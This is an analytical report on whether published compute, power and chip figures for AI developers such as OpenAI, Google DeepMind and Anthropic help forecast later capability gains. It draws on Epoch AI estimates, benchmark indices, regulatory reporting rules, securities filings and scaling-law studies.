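# Do Disclosed Compute and Hardware Holdings of AI Developers Predict Later Capability Progress?

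## What it means for compute figures to predict progress

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips in large data centres. Developers, regulators and outside analysts publish figures on how many of these chips each developer has or how much electrical power supplies them. A figure is a disclosure if the developer publishes or reports it, and an outside estimate if third parties work it out from power use, spending, filings and press reports. "Compute" can mean computing capacity or the amount of computation done. Compute figures predict progress if someone who knows them can forecast the size of later model improvements more accurately than someone who looks only at release dates, benchmark scores and market prices.

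OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the clearest example because no other leading developer has published its capacity year by year. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave the figures in gigawatts of power in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The research group Epoch AI converted those gigawatts into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch also combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The series are shown side by side below, along with OpenAI's revenue.

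| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | OpenAI's compute in use (H100e) | Best ECI score of any model | OpenAI's annualised revenue (billion US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 142.7 (o1) | 6 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 154.7 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | over 20 |

The close correlation between OpenAI's compute and capability is very weak evidence that compute predicts progress, because anything that grew steadily over those years would correlate with capability about as well. The correlation with the best ECI score is 0.99 for the logarithm of compute, 0.99 for the logarithm of revenue, and 0.995 for the calendar year.

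Comparing yearly changes removes the upward trend that compute and capability share. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, while the best ECI score rose by 16.9 points in 2024 and 12.0 in 2025. The smaller gain came in the year when compute grew faster, which shows that a strong correlation between two rising series can disappear when their yearly changes are compared. This is hardly evidence against compute as a predictor, because there are only two data points and Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121.4 to 133.4.

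### What the figures measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most published evidence on compute and capability concerns this quantity, which describes a single model, rather than a company's chip count. Regulators already use training compute as a stand-in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers and would use training compute only to set a floor, because although a regulator can measure it before training starts, it is coarse and its link to capability drifts as algorithms improve.

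Estimates of training compute are also getting hard to find. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compiled data on 62 AI systems and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, whose developers do not release the trained model. Those 19 include every closed system in the sample released in 2026.

Hardware holdings are the AI chips a company owns, whoever uses them. Compute in use means the chips a developer can actually run, owned or rented, for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had perhaps 1.6 million in use at the end of 2025, because Google rents much of its fleet to other firms or uses it for other parts of its business. OpenAI owns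 very little hardware and rents nearly everything, but on Epoch AI's central estimates it may have had slightly more compute in use than Google DeepMind, though the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially. A forecaster who ranked companies by the hardware they own would therefore put Google far ahead of OpenAI, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to separate by compute in use.

R&D compute is the part of compute in use that goes to experiments and training. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. So the 4.5-fold growth in the table overstates the growth in compute available to OpenAI's researchers.

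The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for comparing different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. H100e totals therefore reflect theoretical peak speed, and Epoch has to infer OpenAI's total from the company's disclosed power and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling.

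Fleet speed and training compute are easy to confuse because both are measured in FLOP, fleet speed per second and training compute in total. At peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done all the arithmetic used to train GPT-4 in under two hours. No real training run reaches peak speed or uses a whole fleet, but the calculation shows why a company's hardware is a poor guide to the size of any one run. Training compute can even fall while the fleet grows. OpenAI's fleet grew between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which were less than six months apart, but Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 12 ECI points higher.

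The ECI measures capability using 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them, and models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI cautions that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks and that old scores shift slightly whenever new data are added. In a later edition of the index, the three scores in the table are 126.2, 142.7 and 155.1.

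The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, has a more natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, then set AI models to the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve,

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$ the probability is one half, and that $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds; o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points on its scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. METR's yardstick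 moves too: for METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the group re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and their horizons changed somewhat.

### Correlation, timing and added information

The OpenAI table can establish only that compute and capability are correlated. People who cite such tables usually want to claim something stronger. They may want to claim that a build-up of chips comes before a rise in capability, or that compute figures improve a forecast that already uses dates and scores. These are separate claims, and either could be false even if compute and capability are correlated.

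Both columns of the table use the same dates, so they cannot show whether compute or capability changed first. In the top row, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the date of the compute figure beside it, which is the reverse of the order that prediction requires. The scores also depend on how models are dated. Epoch's records list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Using the publication date would raise the best score at the end of 2024 from 142.7 to 147.1, although Epoch scored the April version.

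Better models could also lead to more compute. Friar describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in more customers, and the customers' money pays for the next round of compute. If that is right, a strong model this year helps explain a large compute fleet next year, so anyone who finds a correlation between compute and capability has to work out which came first in each case.

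Even if compute changes before capabilities do, it might still be useless to a forecaster, because existing forecasts already work without a compute term in their equations. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date alone and found a doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), with signs of faster growth from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, similarly forecasts progress by extending the best models' past scores forward in time.

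To find out whether compute would help, a forecaster has to make two forecasts of the same future score. One uses the dates and scores known today. The other uses those and the compute figures known today. Added predictive information is the amount by which the second forecast's error is smaller, on outcomes that played no part in fitting either of them:

$$\text{added information} = \text{error}(\text{dates, scores}) - \text{error}(\text{dates, scores, compute}).$$

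Disclosure helps a forecaster only if this difference is above zero. The difference can be zero even when the compute figures are accurate and change before capability does.

The trend in a developer's past scores already reflects steady growth in its compute. Compute figures can therefore add new information only through off-trend compute, the part that the developer's past growth did not lead one to expect. OpenAI's case illustrates how small that part may be. If its compute had grown in 2025 at the pace of 2024, it would have ended the year with about 1.45 million H100e. Epoch's central estimate is 1.74 million, which is 20% higher. But the 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, which includes 1.45 million, so OpenAI may have had no surplus over its trend.

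### Predicting and causing

It is tempting to settle the matter by pointing out that models cannot train without chips. That is true, and it answers a different question. Imagine that compute drives all progress, so that capability $C$ depends on compute $K$ by the rule $C = a + b \ln K$, and that $K$ grows by the same factor $g$ every year from a starting value $K_0$. Then after $t$ years

$$C = (a + b \ln K_0) + (b \ln g)\,t,$$

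which is a straight line in time. Someone who has never heard of a data centre could forecast capability perfectly with a ruler. Compute causes everything here and adds no information, until the year when $g$ changes.

Such a change may be coming. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock triples. If two developers together held a fifth of the world's compute and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock kept tripling, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. Their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before they held all of it. Extrapolating from past scores could then produce wrong forecasts, and a compute figure could reveal the slowdown before the scores did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes the same warning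 about its own forecast.

Conversely, a quantity can predict progress without causing it, as revenue might. A forecaster can still use it if it predicts well. But a regulator who wants to slow progress by restricting chips needs to know that compute causes progress, because restricting something merely correlated with capability would have no effect. If the regulator only wants advance notice, it is enough that compute predicts progress, whatever the cause.

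A forecast can predict the trend, meaning roughly where scores will be in a year if progress continues as it has, or a capability jump, meaning a rise well above what the earlier trend implied. Jumps are much harder to predict, but predicting them is probably more useful. The best recent example came in 2024. On the later edition of the ECI, the best score rose only from 126.2 to 130.0 in the fifteen months after GPT-4's release. Then OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by December o1 had reached 142.7, a gain of nearly 13 points in six months. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

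A straight line drawn in June 2024 would have missed this badly. We can't tell from OpenAI's series whether compute figures would have predicted it, because the series starts at the end of 2023 and so has no earlier growth rate to compare with 2024's. A method can track the trend closely and still miss jumps, and averaging its error over many ordinary months will make it look more accurate than it is.

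There are roughly three views on whether compute figures predict progress. The first is that hardware predicts capability, because developers have to secure and power their chips well before they can train better models on them. The second, more sceptical view is that release dates, benchmark scores and market prices already contain nearly everything a forecaster could learn from the hardware figures. The third is that what a developer does with its compute matters more than how much it has. These views differ on two factual questions: whether the developers with more hardware later had the better models, and whether the figures are published early enough to be useful as a warning.

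## Where the figures on developers' compute come from

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to report how many chips it has, though the US government came close to requiring this in 2024. Forecasters therefore rely on what companies tell the public or their investors, and on outside estimates that mostly start from those statements.

### What the law requires

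President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024 but did not publish their answers.

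That September the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to notify it of training runs and clusters above those thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months.

The cluster threshold is easier to picture in chips. Dividing it by an H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations gives

$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \text{ H100s}.$$

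Running at peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The conversion to chips depends on the number format. Many developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast, so the threshold in that format is about 101,000 chips. xAI switched on the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in the month the bureau proposed the rule. Colossus was at nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit operations and just under it in 16-bit ones. Each of the two 24,000-chip clusters that Meta announced in 2024 was well below the threshold in either format.

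President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rule, and the quarterly reports never began. Outside forecasters might not have gained much from them, because the Defense Production Act restricts publication of what companies report under it. The company that possessed a cluster would also have been the one to report it, even if another company used it. Microsoft would therefore have reported most of the chips OpenAI used.

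The EU AI Act does require some compute figures, but only about training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. It must also record how much computation and time the training took, and give regulators the record on request. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer work out training compute from the hardware it used:

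$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the length of the run in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip and $U$ the fraction of that peak the run achieved. A regulator may therefore learn how many chips one training run used, but not how many the developer has. The public learns at most that the model passed the threshold.

American laws use training compute only to decide who is covered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. Neither law requires developers to publish their training compute or hardware holdings.

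Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the same approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. The bill would cover models above 10²⁶ operations and place further duties on developers based on their revenue and their spending on AI development. A "large" developer has spent at least a billion dollars over three years, and a "very large" one at least ten billion. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the registration form would contain only names, offices, owners and contacts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists no hardware reporting elsewhere in the bill. The department would publish a list of registered developers, so a forecaster could learn that each had spent at least a billion dollars.

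| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Compute threshold | Must developers report training compute? | Must they report hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Order revoked, rule never final | 10²⁶ operations per run; 10²⁰ per second per cluster | Yes, for runs above the threshold | Yes, for clusters above the threshold |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations | Yes, to regulators | No |
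| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |

A forecaster can learn little from a threshold, because it shows only whether a model falls above or below it. It can also mislead about capability. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, that model falls below the American threshold, while the less capable GPT-4.5 is well above it.

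Other proposals in Congress would not fill the gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws in place, but had not released its text a week later. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July comes closest to covering hardware. It would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Outside analysts could use the energy data to estimate how many chips a site holds, but they would still have to find out which developer was using them.

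### What companies publish

In January 2026, Friar published OpenAI's power figures, one for each year, to support the commercial argument that the company's revenue grows in step with its compute. Friar did not specify whether each figure describes the end of the year, or whether it covers whole buildings or only the computing equipment inside them, so outside analysts have had to guess.

She also rounded the early figures to a tenth of a gigawatt. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found them no more precise than their labels. The rounding hardly matters for 1.9 GW, but 0.2 GW could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 GW for anything from 0.55 to 0.65. OpenAI's power may therefore have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold in 2024. This is a serious problem for measuring off-trend compute in 2025, because growth in 2024 is the only trend to compare it with.

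Meta and xAI have published chip counts instead. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI points out that Meta never confirmed whether it did. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased model Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips.

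xAI's statements are more useful because they concern particular sites. By the end of 2025 its first Colossus data centre, near Memphis, had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Analysts can compare such claims with satellite images.

The amount of compute a chip count represents also depends on the type of chip. When Anthropic and Amazon expanded their partnership, Anthropic reported that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A Trainium2 performs about two-thirds as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal roughly 656,000 H100e. A million of Nvidia's GB200s, a Blackwell chip, would equal 2.5 million. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave the size of the deal as "up to" 5 GW and said it expected nearly 1 GW to be running by the end of 2026. A forecaster who used the 5 GW figure would be counting capacity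 that may not exist for years, if ever.

### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business to investors, and this requirement has recently led to more disclosure about hardware than AI law has. SpaceX, which bought xAI and now runs it as SpaceXAI, filed an S-1 in May 2026 to register a share sale. In that filing, SpaceX put the combined capacity of its two Colossus sites at about 1.0 GW. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

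Anthropic's S-1, made public in October 2026, gives its compute in dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, at most 27% of it on serving customers. Developers rarely report R&D compute separately, so this is unusually good evidence about it. But Anthropic did not give its capacity in gigawatts or say how that capacity is divided among the four makes of chip it uses.

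The filing's figures for future contracts are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware added up nine deals and got about 800 billion dollars. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a far lower figure from the same filing, presumably because it covers different commitments. Some of the amounts in the Tom's Hardware total are minimums, while others are ceilings or estimates. The deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to 120.5 billion dollars, can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027.

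Converting spending into a number of chips requires a rental price. At $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e. But the price can vary several-fold. Epoch AI derived prices of $1.30 to $1.60 from an August 2025 market survey. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI assumes are Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. On that assumption, Google is paying around $4.50 per H100e-hour. A forecaster who applied the 2025 price to the Google contract would overestimate the compute about threefold.

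### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of compute

A figure in gigawatts can refer to at least three things, so power is a less reliable measure than it looks. Rated power is roughly the most a chip can draw for long periods. IT power is the peak draw of all the computing equipment, including the rest of each server and the network. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

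Epoch AI treats it as 90% likely that OpenAI's figures refer to IT power, partly because the technology industry usually quotes power that way. If they refer to facility power, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of about 1.74 million.

The other difficulty is that newer chips do more work per watt. If a fleet draws IT power $P$, and chip type $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of that power, the fleet's capacity is

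$$\text{H100e} = P \sum_i s_i\,\frac{e_i}{w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and $e_i$ is its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI uses roughly these values:

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,210,000 |

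A gigawatt of GB200s has about 75% more computing capacity than a gigawatt of H100s. The capacity per gigawatt of OpenAI's fleet has also been rising. On Epoch's central estimates, the fleet had 0.52 million H100 equivalents (H100e) per gigawatt at the end of 2023, when it still included many of Nvidia's older A100s, 0.64 million a year later, and 0.92 million at the end of 2025. The capacity OpenAI added during 2025 averaged about 1.04 million H100e per gigawatt.

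OpenAI's power therefore grew 9.5-fold over the two years while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Using gigawatts as a measure of compute would give little more than half the growth that Epoch estimates. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of about three months for installation. If OpenAI got its Blackwells earlier or later than the average customer, the conversion from power to compute is inaccurate.

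### How outside analysts estimate a fleet

When a developer publishes no figures for its power or chips, Epoch AI starts its estimate from the companies that sell the chips. This can take many steps, as in its calculation for Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia sold from Nvidia's quarterly revenue reports and estimates of average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers using Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, along with analysts' estimates for individual firms. Bloomberg analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 5.6% to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

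Epoch then adjusts the shares until they fit Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because an 11% share would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch estimated Google's share at about 9%.

This gives Google roughly 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Epoch adds 3.7 million for Google's own TPUs, which it estimates mainly from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch estimates that only 69% of the total was running, because Nvidia and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, and installation takes weeks or months. Google's fleet was growing so fast that even a short delay left a large share of it uninstalled.

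The last step is to work out DeepMind's part. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, without specifying whether she meant power, money or computing speed. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mostly for running its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. Together these make 46% of the total:

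$$4.98 \text{ million} \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58 \text{ million H100e}.$$

Every number in this calculation is uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a probability distribution. It then repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time with new values drawn from those distributions. The median result is its headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. For DeepMind, that interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million.

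Epoch AI's method depends on the evidence available for each developer. For SpaceXAI, it can mostly count chips site by site. According to its data-centre documentation, Epoch finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and social media posts, then uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. For Anthropic, it uses a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch widens the interval around its estimate.

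| Developer | Main evidence for the end of 2025 | Least certain step | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Chip counts and site analysis | How much of a new phase at Colossus 2 was running | 0.59–0.79 |
| OpenAI | Its own power figure | What kind of power it means, and which chips | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of its power | The power figure itself | 0.84–1.72 |
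| Google DeepMind | Sales of chips to Google | DeepMind's share of Google's chips | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Sales of chips to Meta | The lab's share of Meta's chips | 0.61–1.64 |

The intervals describe how unsure Epoch is about its inputs, not how often its estimates have turned out right, because developers hardly ever publish the true figures. Some of the inputs are close to guesswork. Epoch calls its figure for the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy" and its figure for DeepMind's share in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

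Epoch AI warns in its notes on chip ownership that one company may be clearly ahead of another even when the intervals around their estimates overlap. The estimates of how many Nvidia chips Google and Meta own are uncertain partly because Nvidia's total sales are uncertain, and an error in that total would move both estimates in the same direction.

### Levels are firmer than growth rates

Anthropic's S-1 provided a rare check on a press figure that Epoch had used. The press report said Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch allowed for a range of about $5.7 billion to $8.2 billion. The filing gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but the press figure was evidently close.

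Epoch had already noticed a discrepancy that the filing does not resolve. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 16.3 billion dollars. Anthropic spent about 45% as much, yet OpenAI's memo says it had about 74% as much power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The power figure could also be wrong.

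Epoch has estimated OpenAI's compute in two independent ways, one based on spending and rental prices and the other on power. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e and the power method gives 1.74 million, which is reassuring about the level. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and about 384,000 from power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that both growth rates are compatible with the evidence, but a forecaster looking for a surge above trend might find one with the power method and none with the spending method.

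Anthropic's growth rate is even less reliable, because Epoch had no power figure for 2024 and used a different method for each year. For the end of 2024, it divided an estimated spending rate of 3.58 billion dollars a year by an assumed price of 1.95 dollars per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. The estimate for the end of 2025, 1.19 million H100e, comes from OpenAI's memo. On these estimates, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in a year while its spending grew 2.7-fold. Some of the difference may be real, since chips were getting cheaper to rent, but some of it probably comes from the change of method.

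### What counts as a developer's compute

Some of the differences between estimates come from accounting rules. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, on chips that the developer may not control. Epoch includes these chips in its total for Anthropic, which paid for them, but not in its total for OpenAI, which did not. Including Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, and excluding the cloud companies' chips would lower Anthropic's by roughly 10%.

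Epoch also counts idle chips as used. For Google and Meta, it tries to exclude chips used to select advertisements and recommend posts, although these uses are hard to separate from frontier AI. Estimates by owner and by user will differ more as developers rent chips from each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX. Those chips count toward SpaceX's total by owner and Anthropic's total by user.

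Epoch AI also revises its estimates. When it launched the AI Chip Users explorer, it estimated that SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but its documentation now gives 635,000. A test of whether compute figures would have improved a past forecast must use the estimates available when the forecast was made.

The explorer covers five American developers and no Chinese ones. Its documentation describes only eleven estimates, two for each developer (end of 2024 and end of 2025) and one more for OpenAI (end of 2023).

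## The case that hardware forecasts capability

People who expect hardware to forecast capability argue that better models take more computation, and that developers have to secure the chips well in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) considered training compute the best measure for helping regulators choose which models to examine, because capability tends to rise with it and developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Developers have good reason to estimate it carefully, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million.

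Compute is also hard to fake. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model unless it also finds better algorithms, whereas it might lower a benchmark score without changing the model much. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. They can't detect an algorithm in the same way.

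These arguments concern two different quantities: the data centres that outsiders can see, and the individual training runs that provide the evidence of a link to capability. Heim and Koessler note that a limit on a cluster's speed applies to the "mere possession" of machines, which can serve customers as well as train models. Hardware can forecast capability only if having more of it leads to larger or better training runs, and neither work shows that it does.

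People who cite Heim and Koessler sometimes make stronger claims about compute than they did. They wrote that compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They called compute a very crude proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter.

### Scaling laws

The main reason to expect compute and capability to move together is a set of empirical regularities called scaling laws. During training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that the error $e$ falls as a power of training compute $c$, which gives a straight line in logarithms:

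$$\log e = a + b \log c, \qquad b < 0.$$

If $b$ were −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, whether the developer went from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A developer can therefore fit the line on small models and predict the error of a large one before training it. Steady progress is expensive, however, because each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the last.

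Test scores don't rise steadily as loss falls. They range from the level of guessing to 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Heim and Koessler noted that some abilities appear to arrive suddenly while loss improves smoothly, and that larger models did worse on a few tasks, at least for a while.

Scaling laws also assume that the developer keeps the same training recipe. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while usually using only about 1% as much compute as the main run. They recommended leaving that later compute out of the count. They also warned that the main run might come to matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual. The first reasoning models and the 2024 jump in ECI scores came only a few months later.

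### How much of the difference between models compute explains

The largest statistical study of the link is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. For model $i$, from developer $j$ and period $t$, they estimated

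$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the score corrected for guessing, and the left side turns it into log-odds, which straightens the S-curve. The term $\delta_t$ captures progress that all developers share in a given period, $\nu_j$ captures a developer's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation specific to one model. They calculated compute as $c = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data.

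They found $\beta_c = 0.79$, which means that ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. They then divided the variation in log-odds scores among the terms with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each term's contribution over every possible order of adding the terms. Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all the models, the developer for 14%, and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute accounted for 45% of the variation.

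Mertens and colleagues also expressed the other terms as the increase in compute that would have had the same effect. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates are much less precise for the developers whose hardware forecasters follow most closely. OpenAI's central estimate is about 10, but its standard error is so large that the true figure could be below 1 or in the hundreds.

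The spread in efficiency among a single company's models may matter most to a forecaster. After allowing for developer, period and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th. On a mathematics test the ratio was 186. The 41-fold gap is worth about 1.3 in log-odds, while a 4.5-fold increase in training compute, as large as the growth of OpenAI's whole fleet in 2025, would add about 0.5. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute a developer would put into its next model could still badly misjudge how good that model would be.

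### The claim about the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' headline result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The underlying figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Both are shares of a single model's score, unlike the 32%, which is a share of the differences among 809 models.

Each percentage is a share of one model's score, so it depends on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. The 88% therefore mainly describes why GPT-4.5 is better than a tiny model. The change from one frontier model to a later one is more informative for forecasting. Mertens and colleagues broke down that change too, and repeated the analysis with DeepSeek V3 as the later model after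 removing the closed models whose compute they had taken from an outside estimator.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
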